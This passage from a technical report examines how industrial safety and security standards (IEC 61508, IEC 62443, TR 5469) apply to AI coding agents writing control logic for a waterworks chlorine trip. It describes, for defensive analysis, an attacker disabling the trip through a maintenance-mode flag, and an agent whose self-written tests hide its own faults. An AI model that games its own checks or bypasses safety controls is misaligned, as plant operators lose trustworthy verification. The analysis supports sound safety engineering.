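- **Engineering to SIS.** The plant can keep this path closed except during an approved change to the trip.
- **Controllers to SIS.** If the SIS may only send its status and never accept data, nobody can use the "maintenance mode" flag to disable the trip.
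- **Engineering to the supplier's cloud.** Project data leaves the plant here, and the model's proposed edits come back.

A waterworks that runs its standard and safety programs on one controller cannot separate the controller and SIS zones as cleanly. It would have to treat the shared controller and its project as a single zone and apply the stricter of the two zones' targets under each heading. The dosing program would then need SL 3 for authentication, even though it has no SIL.

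*A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026) notes that security levels express a zone's target but do not select the rules that a conduit enforces. A vector therefore does not specify how to set up a firewall. Someone at the waterworks still has to decide which identity may send a new program to which controller, and whether the agent has its own identity.

### What changes between SL 2 and SL 3

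For a plant with a coding agent, the most relevant requirements in Part 3-3 concern who is connecting, what they may do and whether anyone has altered the software.

| Subject | SL 2 | Added at SL 3 |
|---|---|---|
| People logging in | Each person has a unique identity | A second factor, such as a token, for access through an untrusted network |
| Software logging in | Software processes and devices authenticate themselves | Each has a unique identity, and hardware protects its credentials |
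| Authorisation | The system enforces permissions for people, software and devices | A supervisor can temporarily override a person's permissions |
| Software integrity | The system detects, records and reports unauthorised changes | It automatically notifies chosen people |
| Proof of who acted | No requirement | The system can establish whether a particular person took an action |

SL 1 does not require software processes to authenticate, so an agent could connect to a controller without proving what it is. The levels do not require a unique identity, which would let the plant tell one agent from another, until SL 3.

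Some of the most useful controls appear only at SL 4, which requires two people to approve actions that could seriously affect the process and extends proof of who took an action from people to software. A waterworks whose targets stop at SL 3 has to add those requirements itself if it wants two engineers to approve every program an agent has written, or a reliable record of which edits the agent made.

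At every level, the integrity requirement covers only unauthorised changes, meaning those made by someone or something without the necessary privileges. If the plant has given the agent permission to edit the dosing block and the agent removes the flow correction, that change is authorised, and the system would record it as normal work.

### Why the safety arithmetic fails against an attacker

Suppose the waterworks expects one competent attack in 100 years and adds it to the causes in its calculation for the chlorine trip. With the same alarm and trip as before, the result is 0.01 × 0.1 × 5×10⁻³ = 5×10⁻⁶ overdoses a year, a tenth of the tolerable frequency.

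But an attacker at the engineering workstation can change the dosing program and set the "maintenance mode" flag in the same session. The trip is then certain to fail, so the result becomes 0.01 × 0.1 × 1, or 10⁻³ a year, twenty times the tolerable frequency. The trip's PFD accounts for hardware faults but not for somebody switching the trip off. The hard-wired alarm still helps, since nobody can disable it over the network. But an attacker could wait for a night when little water is flowing and the operator is busy, so one failure in ten is probably too optimistic.

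The estimate of one attack in 100 years is no more reliable. BSI's *Technical Guide* (2025), a white paper from the British standards body, notes that failure statistics for past components do not generally describe how digital technology fails, especially when an adversary is involved. Intruders may also stay hidden for some time and strike when they can do the most damage.

An agent's mistakes fall between these two cases. The agent does not choose the worst moment to fail, but a single misunderstanding can affect more than one layer. Multiplying the usual PFDs would therefore be wrong here too, even without an attacker.

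### No exchange rate between SL and SIL

An SL 2 zone has a set of security capabilities, but an SL doesn't set a figure for the chance that an attacker of the corresponding kind will get through, as a SIL does for the chance of failure. *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (2017) therefore finds no simple match between the two scales. The difference also appears at the waterworks, where the SIL 2 trip is in a zone with mostly SL 3 targets, and so is an engineering workstation that has no SIL.

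The railway framework proposes SL 1 as the minimum for any system with a SIL, because the accidental misuse that SL 1 addresses is also a safety hazard. Part 3-3 has 41 requirements for SL 1. Railway safety standards directly cover more than half of them, and good practice usually covers about another quarter. Safety cases normally leave out the remaining quarter, which suggests that even careful safety work misses some basic security.

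A draft European standard for machinery, prEN 50742, links the scales in another way. *Converging Safety and Security* (2026) describes its "safety-related security levels", which engineers derive from what would happen if someone corrupted a safety function. Level 0 requires no particular security measures, either because the equipment is isolated or because corruption would not affect safety. Like a SIL, the level starts from the consequence, but it specifies a set of protections rather than a probability. Starting from the consequence is useful for a coding agent because a team can work out what a corrupted dosing block would do to the water without first deciding whether the agent counts as an attacker.

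### How each discipline relies on the other

The safety standards mostly leave security to other documents. The third edition of Part 1 of IEC 61508 will contain security requirements only for the hazard and risk analysis, according to IEC (2026). In that analysis, the waterworks would have to consider whether someone could cause the overdose on purpose. For later steps, the standard refers readers to IEC 62443, and to a 2019 technical report, IEC TR 63069, for guidance on coordinating safety and security. A working group is now turning that report into a technical specification. Rudy Belliardi, secretary of the IEC committee responsible for both subjects, calls this work "a challenge by itself" in *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (Belliardi, 2026), though his slides give his personal opinions.

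BSI's white paper explains why coordination is difficult by listing 24 common assumptions that can mislead engineers, several of them about the other discipline. Safety and security teams may each assume that the other's protections are perfect. If the waterworks' security team accepts a weak conduit because it expects the trip to catch any overdose, while the safety team assumes that nobody can tamper with the trip, each is relying on protection the other has not provided. BSI also denies that a safety approval includes a security approval, since the people who sign it may have no security expertise.

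Safety engineers may also overlook the harm that security measures can do. A system that locks an account after several wrong passwords could keep an operator from stopping the pump. IEC 62443 does not allow authentication to hinder emergency actions. BSI also warns that a higher SIL or SL than the risk justifies can make equipment needlessly restrictive and costly.

The conflict over updates is harder to resolve. A safety system's approval is valid only while the system stays the same, but security depends on changing software as people discover new weaknesses. BSI concludes that plants cannot fully settle it by freezing the safety system and surrounding it with security that adapts, because security also restricts how engineers may design the safety system. A coding agent could help a plant prepare and test security fixes sooner, but each fix to the trip would reopen its safety approval,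 and the agent's own model may change between fixes.

### What is the agent in this scheme?

IEC 62443 has no category for coding agents. Its term "user" covers people, software processes and devices, and other parts of the standard deal with components and service providers. An agent can be described as a user, a component or a service provider, and the choice determines which requirements apply.

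If the agent works as the engineer's assistant, under the engineer's login, the plant needs no new accounts. But the agent then has every permission the engineer has, including access to the safety program if the engineer has left it open. The audit record also becomes less useful, because at SL 3 the system can prove that the engineer's account changed the dosing block, but not whether the engineer or the agent decided on the change.

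If the plant treats the agent as a software process with its own account, the agent can have narrower permissions than the engineer, such as the right to edit the dosing program but not to load it into a controller. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* describes conduits that recognise the identity a session presents and allow only the flows the zone model permits. The plant could then close the conduit to the SIS for the agent while leaving it open to engineers. However, the identity belongs to the account, so if the supplier replaces the language model, the new one inherits the old one's credentials and permissions even if nobody has checked that it can be trusted.

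An agent could in principle obtain a capability level as a component under Part 4-2, which sets requirements for individual products, including software applications. Part 4-1 covers how suppliers develop those products. "SL-C 3" would mean that the agent supports the logins, permissions and records an SL 3 system needs. It would not measure whether the agent writes correct ladder logic, so a buyer who took it as a grade for the code would make the same mistake as with "a SIL 2 agent".

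When the language model runs in a supplier's cloud, the requirements for untrusted networks apply. At SL 2, the system must be able to refuse access requests until someone in an assigned role approves them, and to block all traffic that isn't expressly allowed. At SL 3, it must also be able to cut all outside connections. The waterworks would therefore need a way to maintain its dosing program without the agent. It would also depend on the supplier, whose changes it cannot control. BSI notes that every software-based system relies on something beyond its owner's direct control, and that a security boundary drawn around the plant can hide this dependence.

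More than one description can fit a product such as Siemens' agent. The software on the workstation is a component, it runs as a process on an engineer's behalf, and its model may be in the cloud. A plant that picks only one description will miss some of the requirements. Treating the agent as a software process with its own account probably gives the plant the most control, because the plant can then limit the agent's permissions separately from the engineer's. The plant could also give the agent its own zone; Control Global's *IEC 62443 and zero trust* describes zones as small as one device or one application. Every edit would then have to cross a conduit, where the plant could check it, before entering the engineering zone.

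Belliardi raises a difficulty for all four choices. Conventional security assigns fixed roles, but agents can change theirs. In Antomatix's test of Siemens' agent, one sentence from the user switched the agent from giving advice to editing. Unless the plant changes the account's permissions at the same time, the agent needs editing rights from the start, even while it is only supposed to answer questions.

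### Current editions and work on AI

The current edition of Part 3-3 dates from 2013, before language models could write programs. A second edition is in preparation, as are new editions of Parts 4-1 and 4-2. Part 2-1, which covers the owner's security programme, has a 2024 edition. According to *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025), that edition grades parts of the programme on a separate four-step maturity scale, from "initial" to "improving". A plant's rules for supervising an agent would fall largely under this part, since a technical level does not measure whether people follow them.

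One of the draft European amendments, CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), would delete Part 4-2's separate clause on least privilege, the principle that each user gets only the permissions a task requires. The authorisation requirements apply the same principle, so the deletion would not necessarily weaken it. Plants should still check the final wording, because least privilege is one of the few requirements in the standard that directly limit what an agent can damage.

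ISA's position paper on industrial AI (November 2025) relies on existing frameworks such as IEC 62443. Belliardi agrees that AI in manufacturing still has to meet current standards, but lists several difficulties, including that plants may be unable to reproduce an incident or audit what led to it, and that random variation makes the risk hard to quantify. His committee has started a series on industrial agents, IEC 63718, with five initial parts on subjects such as development and design patterns, most of them still at the preparatory stage. Slides on the website of NIST, the American standards institute, identify no standard for agentic AI in production environments. Belliardi considers security standards for factories that rely heavily on AI more urgent than the safety standards, and further behind.

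## Does a coding agent qualify as a development tool under the safety standards?

An agent that writes the chlorine trip's program does not run inside the trip, so it fits IEC 61508's category of offline support tools if it cannot change a running controller. The requirements for such tools are much harder for an agent to meet. They date from 2010 and suit compilers and test programs, whose behaviour engineers can specify in advance.

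### Three classes of tool

The IEC 61508 standard classifies offline tools by how their errors can affect the finished program. The ordinary examples in the table come from *IEC 61508* (EL-Sayed, 2024), a talk from the certification company UL Solutions.

| Class | What an error in the tool can do | Ordinary example | Similar work by an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Nothing to the executable program | A text editor | Explaining the trip's logic to an engineer |
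| T2 | Leave a fault undetected | A tool that measures test coverage | Writing tests for the trip |
| T3 | Introduce a fault | A compiler | Writing the trip's logic |

An agent that edits requirements is harder to classify. EL-Sayed lists requirements tools under T1 if they cannot generate code. But an ordinary requirements tool stores what people type, whereas an agent asked to tidy the document could change the trip limit from 4.0 to 40 milligrams per litre. T3 is the safer choice because its definition includes output that contributes indirectly to the executable program, as requirements do. Under T1, the agent would need neither qualification (formal evidence that a tool is fit for its use) nor a risk analysis. EL-Sayed considers the lack of a risk analysis a deficiency of the current edition, even for conventional tools.

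An agent can do T2 and T3 work in one session. Suppose the specification requires the valve to close when chlorine stays above the limit for 10 seconds, and the agent misreads this as 10 minutes. It writes a 10-minute timer and a test that expects the same delay, so the test passes. A compiler and a separate test tool would be unlikely to make matching errors, but here a single misreading causes the fault and hides it. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) describes the same problem in ordinary software. Developers rarely write tests before they prompt an AI tool, and when the AI writes both the code and the tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence. A plant should therefore treat such a session as T3, and not count the agent's tests as evidence until someone has compared them with the specification.

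If the agent can also load a program into a controller while the plant is running, it becomes an online support tool, which IEC 61508 treats as an element of the safety system itself. For the SIL 2 chlorine trip, the agent would then need a systematic capability of SC 2. That would be very hard to show for a language model, because its behaviour comes from training and not from a design that engineers can trace to requirements. The waterworks can avoid the problem by giving the agent no credentials for loading programs and having a person load them.

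### What a tool has to show

A plant has to justify its choice of offline tools. T2 and T3 tools must meet additional requirements, which a compiler can do fairly easily.

| Requirement | Compiler | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| A specification or manual that defines the tool's behaviour | The language definition and the manual | A description of features, but no rule for which program should follow from a request |
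| An assessment of how the tool can fail | A list of known faults, plus the general risk of wrong translation | Most of the mistakes a programmer can make, and some others |
| Evidence that the tool conforms to its specification (T3) | Tests with known correct results | Tests on sample tasks, many of which have several acceptable answers |
| A record of the tool in the configuration baseline, the list of exact versions behind a program | A version number and settings | The model, its settings, the instructions, the connected tools and the files it read |
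| Qualification of each new version | Occasional work, at a time the plant chooses | Repeated work, possibly at a time the supplier chooses |

The lack of a complete specification causes most of the other difficulties. A tester can use a language definition to work out what a compiled program should do, and check that it does. No equivalent document defines the correct ladder logic for "stop dosing if the chlorine gets too high". The instruction does not specify a limit, a delay or a response to analyser failure. An agent has to fill in these details, and the plant cannot call its output a malfunction if nothing defined the correct output.

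The failure assessment is also vague. *Test tool qualification for functional safety*, by the test-tool maker LDRA, reproduces the clause, which requires developers to determine how much they rely on a T2 or T3 tool, identify failures that could affect the executable software, and take "appropriate mitigation measures". LDRA points out that the standard does not explain what those measures might be. According to EL-Sayed, the standard also does not scale the tool requirements to the SIL. For an agent, the assessment would have to cover actions as well as wrong code. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026), for instance, lists the unauthorised deletion of critical files among the risks.

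Many developers justify a tool by its past use. EL-Sayed gives the example of a SIL 2 product whose developers defended their compiler by saying that it was highly regarded in the industry and that they had used it successfully on many projects. A similar record would be weaker evidence for a coding agent, because the earlier projects may have used a different model, and success with conveyor programs is little evidence that the agent can program a chlorine trip correctly.

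### Three kinds of variation

People often call language models "non-deterministic", which can refer to random sampling, sensitivity to small changes in the input, or a change of model. Each causes a different problem for a plant that wants to qualify a tool, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Random sampling makes an agent give different answers to the same request. A language model writes one token, or short piece of text, at a time. As *IACDM* (2026) explains, it selects each token from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. If the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to "AND" and 0.1 to "OR" at one point in the trip's logic, about one run in ten will contain "OR" there, and the valve may close under the wrong conditions. Small chances of choosing a different token add up over a long program. If the model had a 99.9 percent chance of choosing its preferred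 token at each of 1,000 steps, it would produce its preferred program in only 37 percent of runs.

A setting called temperature controls how much the model favours likely tokens. If p is a token's original probability and T is the temperature, the new probability is proportional to

p^(1/T)

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay at 0.9 and 0.1. At 0.5, they become about 0.99 and 0.01, and as the temperature approaches zero, the model always chooses "AND". If a supplier offers this setting, a plant can use it to remove most of the deliberate randomness. A hosted model's output may still vary slightly, because the servers process many customers' requests together and the grouping can affect rounding.

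Repeatable output can still be wrong. If the model assigned a probability of 0.9 to the wrong operator, a temperature of zero would make it choose that operator every time, so the error would become systematic. Low temperature also hides useful variation between runs. If an engineer runs the same request ten times at a normal setting and gets "AND" in nine programs and "OR" in one, they know which line to examine.

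Even when sampling is completely fixed, an agent remains sensitive to changes in its input. If an engineer renames a tag from "CL2_HIGH" to "AIT_204_H", or writes "shut off dosing" instead of "close the valve", the agent may produce different logic, because every word it reads can affect the probabilities. A compiler, by contrast, gives a program with a renamed variable the same behaviour. Agents such as Siemens' read the whole project, so editing an unrelated block or a comment also changes the input. This limits what a validation test can prove. A plant could test the agent on 200 sample tasks and get the same correct results every time, but the next real task would still be a new input, and a correct answer to a similar request would not guarantee a correct answer to this one.

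Changing the model can alter the output for every input. The supplier may replace the model to improve it, lower its cost or fix a security problem, and the new model may do better on average while failing at a task the old one handled well. Changes to the supplier's hidden instructions, search system or tools can have similar effects, even if the model's name stays the same. A plant can prevent these changes by running a fixed copy on its own computers, an option Beckhoff offers. If the agent is hosted, the plant can ask the supplier for a fixed version, but can use it only while the supplier keeps it available.

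Fixing the version and the sampling settings is still worthwhile because investigators can then repeat the session that produced a faulty block, and the plant can choose when to requalify the agent. But the agent remains sensitive to its input. This is probably the most serious of these problems for qualification, since the plant will always give the agent tasks that were not in the tests.

### The draft amendment for railway software

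European railway engineers have begun to address some of these problems in a draft amendment to EN 50716, the railway software standard, which uses the same T1 to T3 classes. CENELEC, the European electrical standards body, circulated the draft in April 2026, and publication is planned for April 2027. According to iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, the amendment adds explanations and guidance but no new technical requirements, because its drafters judged that standards for AI in safety-critical work were still too immature to support them.

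The draft confirms that tools in all three classes can include AI. EN 50716's table of software architecture techniques has an entry for AI and machine learning, but the draft clarifies that the table concerns software that runs on the railway and does not directly apply to support tools or to the production of source code. The draft's examples of generative AI include writing code from a plain-language specification, which would be T3 work, and creating test cases from requirements and comparing test results with expected ones, which would both be T2.

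For cloud tools with evolving models, the draft advises developers to consider keeping local copies and to record the versions of models, data sets and external services. It says this may require the supplier's cooperation or the developer's own tracking system. If the waterworks followed this advice, it could identify which model wrote a faulty dosing block and perhaps run that model again, but neither step would show that the block was correct. The draft's guidance on checking output, keeping roles independent and ensuring staff are competent is more relevant to correctness, but it is informative, not binding.

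### Trusting the checked output instead

If a plant cannot qualify an agent, it can check the agent's output instead. IEC 61508 allows for this, because its tool clause refers to effective measures to control failures caused by a tool's faults. Other standards go further and lower the requirements for a tool when its users can detect its errors. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, does this with tool confidence levels (TCLs), and the aviation document DO-330 does it with tool qualification levels (TQLs).

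| Scheme | What determines the level | Levels, least to most demanding | Effect of an independent check of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, current edition | What the tool's errors could do | T1, T2, T3 | The class stays the same, but the plant can control the resulting faults |
| ISO 26262 | What the tool's errors could do, and how likely users are to detect them | TCL1 to TCL3 | With high confidence in detection, the level drops to TCL1, which needs no qualification |
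| DO-330 | The tool's role, and how critical the aircraft software is | TQL-5 to TQL-1 | The tool needs no qualification |

The effort needed to qualify a tool can vary widely. FAS's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), from a forum of aviation software specialists, gives the example of a program that turns diagrams into source code for the most critical aircraft software. If nobody reviews the code against the diagrams, the generator is at TQL-1 and has to meet 76 objectives, compared with 14 for a tool at TQL-5, the level for most tools. If people verify the code independently of the generator, the generator needs no qualification.

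FAS notes that aviation projects typically do not qualify their compilers either, because tests of the finished application verify the compiler's output. This is the best precedent for using an unqualified coding agent, but the two tools differ in important ways. A compiler starts from source code that defines what the program should do. An agent may start from an incomplete sentence, so a reviewer has to decide what the program should do before judging whether it does so. Compiler faults are also rare enough that the tests mainly find programmers' mistakes, whereas the review of an agent's code has to find the tool's own mistakes.

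Checking the output saves much less work when the agent acts as a tester. A reviewer can examine a dosing block that the agent wrote, but if the agent reviews a block and reports no faults, the reviewer can verify that report only by looking for faults again. According to FAS, an independent check of a tool that detects errors has to include the activity the tool was meant to replace. FAS also explains that tools used to build or verify another tool at TQL-1 to TQL-4 need qualification themselves if nobody verifies their output. An agent that writes a test harness could therefore fall under this rule even if it never touches the program the harness tests.

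### How the next edition would grade an agent

The third edition of IEC 61508 would bring the standard closer to the automotive and aviation approach. As EL-Sayed explains the planned scheme, it first asks whether a tool can introduce errors into a safety function or only fail to detect them. It then combines the answer with the function's SIL and with how well the user can detect the tool's errors, which gives a level of required confidence called TUS, from 1 to 4. An agent that writes trip logic can introduce errors, so the waterworks would use these values:

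| How the plant detects the agent's errors | SIL 2 trip | SIL 3 trip |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent's direct output, for instance by reviewing the logic | No level required | TUS 1 |
| In something derived from it, for instance by testing the compiled program | TUS 1 | TUS 2 |
| By neither method | TUS 2 | TUS 3 |

At TUS 2, the scheme highly recommends measures that include the plant assessing the tool where it will be used, controlling its configuration, and having evidence from earlier use. From TUS 3 upward, it also highly recommends evidence of how the supplier specified the tool and verified it against that specification. The supplier of a general language model would struggle to provide this evidence.

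Under this scheme the same agent could need no level for one task and TUS 3 for another, so the level applies to a particular use of the agent and not to the product. This suits a tool that can switch tasks within a session. The scheme also relies heavily on the plant's claim that it will detect the agent's errors. A waterworks could avoid every qualification requirement for its SIL 2 trip by claiming that its engineers would notice any mistake in the logic, so an assessor would need good evidence for that claim.

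IEC's draft *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) makes the scheme a binding annex, though the values could still change before publication. IEC registered the final draft of this part for formal approval on 1 June 2026.

### What makes a check independent

The most independent check would not depend on an agent's judgement. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes agents that write security software in SPARK, a restricted form of the programming language Ada, together with the statements a theorem prover needs to verify it. The prover then shows whether the code meets its specification, whoever wrote it. Confidence in the code therefore depends on the prover and the specification rather than on the agent. If the specification sets the trip limit at 40 milligrams per litre, a program with that limit will pass, even if that limit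 is wrong. A person who understands chlorine dosing still has to approve the specification, and the agent must not be able to change it afterwards.

Simpler checkers can give code a better score for unnecessary precautions. In *Generation and Verification*, Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026) tested a coding assistant for safety-critical car software at the supplier AUMOVIO. They scored code with a checker that looks for patterns associated with good practice. In C, their best model's code broke 1.22 coding rules per function, against 2.45 for AUMOVIO's own production code. The model's code scored better mainly because it took more precautions. For example, AUMOVIO's engineers had often left out a check because another part of the program already guaranteed the condition, but the model added it anyway. These extra checks take up memory and make timing harder to analyse. Zinovyeva and colleagues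 did not test whether the functions worked correctly, so the lower count is not evidence that the generated code was safer.

Their assistant lets developers run the checker themselves, on any code, instead of leaving the decision to the agent. They argue that "a check the agent can skip is not a reliable check". They also warn that a code generator and a checker from the same model family may miss the same defect. A second agent's review of the chlorine trip is therefore weaker evidence if both agents use the same model, even with separate accounts and different instructions. In a two-week pilot, six of nine developers said the assistant's code followed the rules always or most of the time, but only one chose "always". The group is too small for firm conclusions, but the answers suggest that the developers kept checking the code despite good scores.

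Reviewers of embedded software, which controls physical equipment, also need evidence that they cannot get from reading the code. *Agentic Agile-V* (2026) allows agents to help with drivers and test harnesses for this software, but not to bypass timing and safety checks or tests with real hardware connected. At the waterworks, a tester could run such a hardware test by connecting the actual safety controller to a simulated analyser and measuring how long the valve signal takes to appear. This would reveal the 10-minute timer, provided the tester took the expected 10 seconds from the specification rather than from the agent's test file.

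### Can people review well enough?

*Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* observes that coding agents move much of an engineer's work from writing code to verifying it. If the waterworks keeps the same number of reviewers while an agent produces five times as many changes, each change gets a fifth as much attention. The order in which people and AI do the work may also matter.

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) models this effect for hazard analysis. Usually, an AI drafts the analysis and a person reviews it. Siddique argues that the draft narrows the reviewer's thinking. The reviewer tends to stay within the AI's categories, spends most of the time checking what the AI wrote, and doubts any hazard it did not list. Managers who get a draft in minutes may also allow less time for the review.

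Siddique gives each effect a number. The reviewer can still think of 80 percent of the possible hazards, spends 30 percent of the effort looking for new ones, keeps 70 percent of the findings that the AI lacks, and has 60 percent of the former time. Suppose a person working alone would find 85 percent of the hazards and the AI 65 percent. The expected share found together is then

0.65 + 0.35 × (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85) ≈ 0.68

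The reviewer finds only about 9 percent of the hazards that the AI missed, and the pair finds fewer hazards than the person would have found alone. Other arrangements do better in the model. The share of hazards found is 84 percent if the AI only formats documents and checks cross-references, 88 percent if people and the AI work separately and then combine their findings, and 90 percent if a person finishes an analysis first and the AI then looks for gaps.

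These figures are illustrative, and Siddique states that nobody has measured the parameters in real safety work. The comparison also favours separate work, because its 88 percent is for three human analysts, while the 68 percent for AI-first review is for one reviewer. With one analyst, Siddique's formula for separate work gives about 84 percent, slightly less than the person alone, and with three reviewers AI-first review reaches 73 percent. The paper's threshold for AI-first review also appears to be wrong. Siddique states that the AI would have to find at least 74 percent of the hazards for the pair to match the person alone, but the formula gives about 84 percent. Multiplying the effects is questionable too, because reviewers find the obvious hazards first, so one with 60 percent of the time would probably find more than 60 percent of the hazards. AI-first review still does worst after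 these corrections, but the size of its disadvantage is uncertain.

Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Consulting is very different from safety engineering, but the result is some evidence against assuming that a person with an AI draft will do at least as well as a person without one.

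The argument applies only partly to code review. A reviewer who checks a dosing block line by line can spot a wrong operator. Omissions are closer to what Siddique describes. If the agent left out the flow correction, every line may still be correct, and a reviewer who starts from the code sees nothing that points to the omission. The waterworks could have an engineer write down the required behaviour and the main test cases before opening the agent's code. This takes more time than reading a finished block, and the plant would have to protect that time from the schedule pressure in Siddique's model. The engineer would also need to know the process and read SCL well.

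*Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) classifies uses of language models in safety-critical engineering by how autonomously the model works, how much impact its output has, and how easily people can inspect that output. At the waterworks, a new 20-line trip block has a high impact but is easy to inspect. A bulk change to 400 drive parameters may be more dangerous than it looks, because few people would read every value. Thomas and Wagner warn against relying too much on these tools, but also against rejecting them without good reason. A ban could rule out uses like the one in Siddique's model, where an AI looks for gaps after a person has finished and can only add to the hazards already found.

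Siddique concludes that safety assessors should qualify the whole workflow instead of the tool. They would have to ask who did the analysis first and what the reviewer had already seen, because two hazard tables can look identical even if a person thought through one and only edited an AI's draft of the other. The coming standards may not require this. The 2025 draft of the third edition of IEC 61508 leaves AI to external guidance. One likely source is ISO/IEC TS 22440-1, a specification in preparation. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, it will set requirements for using AI to design, develop and verify safety functions. The specification's committee draft has an annex on AI-based software tools. Siddique objects that the annex covers whether people can catch incorrect output but does not distinguish a person who reviews an AI's draft from one who has already done the analysis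 alone.

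## What levels have been proposed for AI itself?

The tool classes in IEC 61508 depend on what a tool's errors could do, whatever technology the tool uses. Since about 2020, engineers have also tried to grade AI as a technology, partly because the standard's current edition, from 2010, barely mentions AI.

### A single entry in the 2010 edition

The 2010 edition's table of techniques for designing safety software lists "artificial intelligence / fault correction" as not recommended from SIL 2 upwards. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022) treats this entry as a general warning against AI in safety systems, because AI can make software harder to understand, predict and test. It adds that the standards for nuclear plants and aircraft software also rule out AI at high integrity levels.

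In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Braband, of the train maker Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the inspection company TÜV Rheinland, interpret the entry more narrowly. They think it concerns AI that corrects faults or rearranges a control system after a fault, which would make the system unpredictable. It would not cover an AI model that designers include from the start, because that model would be a feature of the system and not a reaction to a fault. This interpretation fits the words "fault correction" better. Under both interpretations, the entry concerns software that runs in the safety system, so it does not prevent a waterworks from using an agent to write the program for a SIL 2 trip.

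### Six usage levels

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, offers a much fuller scheme. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Its classification, presented as an example rather than a requirement, sorts AI by usage level, which describes how the AI relates to a safety function, and by technology class, which describes how far known engineering methods can assure it.

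| Usage level | Meaning | Example at the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | The AI runs in the safety system, and automated decisions are possible | A neural network decides when to close the chlorine valve |
| A2 | The AI runs in the safety system, but automated decisions are not possible | A neural network checks the trip's analyser for drift and informs staff |
| B1 | Developers use the AI only to build the safety system, and the resulting function can make automated decisions | An agent writes the trip's logic |
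| B2 | Developers use the AI only to build the safety system, and the resulting function cannot make automated decisions | An agent writes a screen that shows the trip's test history |
| C | The AI is not part of a safety function but can affect one indirectly | An agent edits the dosing program |
| D | The AI is not part of a safety function, and segregation and behaviour control prevent any effect on one | An agent writes summaries from an isolated copy of the project |

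TR 5469 gives an offline support tool as the example for both usage levels B1 and B2. These levels do not correspond to tool classes T2 and T3, because the usage level depends on what the finished function does, not on what the tool's errors could do. An agent that only writes tests for the chlorine trip would be a T2 tool, but its usage level would be B1 because the trip closes the valve without human approval.

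Much of an agent's ordinary work would be at level C, which the report illustrates with an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. The calculation for the chlorine trip assumed that the dosing loop fails once in ten years. If an agent's edits made the loop fail once a year, the same alarm and trip would let through 5×10⁻⁴ overdoses a year, ten times the tolerable frequency. The plant would then need a SIL 3 trip, even though the agent had never opened the safety program.

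For the same reason, locking the safety program is not enough to put an agent at level D. The agent's edits could still cause more overdoses that the trip would have to stop. A separate limit on the pump's speed, which the agent could not change, would bring the agent closer to level D.

The definitions do not mention coding agents, so the following table is one interpretation of where the four kinds of contact belong.

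| Contact | Agent works on the chlorine trip | Agent works on the dosing loop |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | B1 if engineers use it to design the trip | C |
| Offline work | B1, or B2 for functions that only inform people | C |
| Configuration and deployment | B1 during development, but A1 if the agent can change a trip in service | C |
| Live command | A1 | C |

The dosing column shows a weakness of the scheme. An agent that explains why the pump has stopped has the same usage level as one that raises the chlorine target while the plant is running.

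### Three technology classes

An AI technology is in class I if engineers can develop and review it using existing functional safety standards. It is in class II if those standards are not sufficient but engineers can identify extra requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. It is in class III if no known extra methods can achieve that reduction. TR 5469 combines these classes with the usage levels as follows.

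| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2 and C | Apply the risk reduction concepts of existing standards | Apply those concepts with extra requirements suited to the usage level | No suitable properties and methods known at the time of publication |
| D | Apply the concepts of existing standards | Same as class I | Same as class I |

The table does not include the SIL. A trip that needs SIL 1 and one that needs SIL 3 can be in the same cell, so a plant still has to derive the required level from the hazard. The table also does not list the extra requirements for class II, but other chapters of the report discuss possible measures, such as further testing, diverse redundant channels, and a supervision function that keeps the system within safe limits.

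Different parts of one product can belong to different classes. TR 5469 gives the example of a neural network that runs on C++ libraries. The libraries are in class I because engineers can review them by conventional methods, while the trained model is more likely to be in class II or III. In a coding agent, the code that checks permissions and starts the compiler could similarly be in class I, even if the language model is not.

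At every usage level except D, the table allows only static, offline learning, so the model has to finish learning during development. If it kept learning in use, its behaviour would gradually move away from what engineers had tested. This matters less at level D, because the AI cannot affect the safety function.

An agent whose language model does not learn in use appears to meet this condition. However, the supplier can replace the model with another that also learned offline, and an agent that saves notes may act on them in later sessions. Both change the agent's behaviour after the tests, which the condition is meant to prevent. A plant could treat the saved notes as part of the tool's configuration, along with the model version.

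### Is a language model in class II or class III?

TR 5469 lists obstacles to verifying AI, including the lack of a specification written in advance, limited test coverage, unpredictable behaviour, and drift over time. These obstacles also apply to a general language model that has to write whatever program an engineer describes. If such a model ran inside the trip and decided when to close the valve, class III would be the natural choice, because engineers would have no established method for finding the unusual combinations of readings that it handles incorrectly.

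The case for class II is stronger when the model only helps to write the trip's program. For example, the plant can assure the program by checking it against an approved specification with a theorem prover, without predicting how the model behaves. TR 5469 allows this view, because it states that the effectiveness of extra methods varies with the application and usage level. The same language model could therefore be in class III when it runs inside the trip and in class II when it is used as a tool to write the program.

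One objection to counting checks on the output is that the class is supposed to describe the technology, and almost any AI could move to class II as soon as someone promises to review its work. But class II requires methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction, and a promise to read the code carefully does not show that the review will achieve it. On the present evidence, an agent that works from a plain-language request, with only human review afterwards, probably belongs in class III.

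A waterworks could make a case for class II by limiting the agent to a small set of well-specified tasks and fixing the model version. People would have to write the specifications, and the plant would have to measure how many of the agent's faults its own checks catch. A new model or a wider range of tasks could put the agent back in class III until the plant repeated those measurements.

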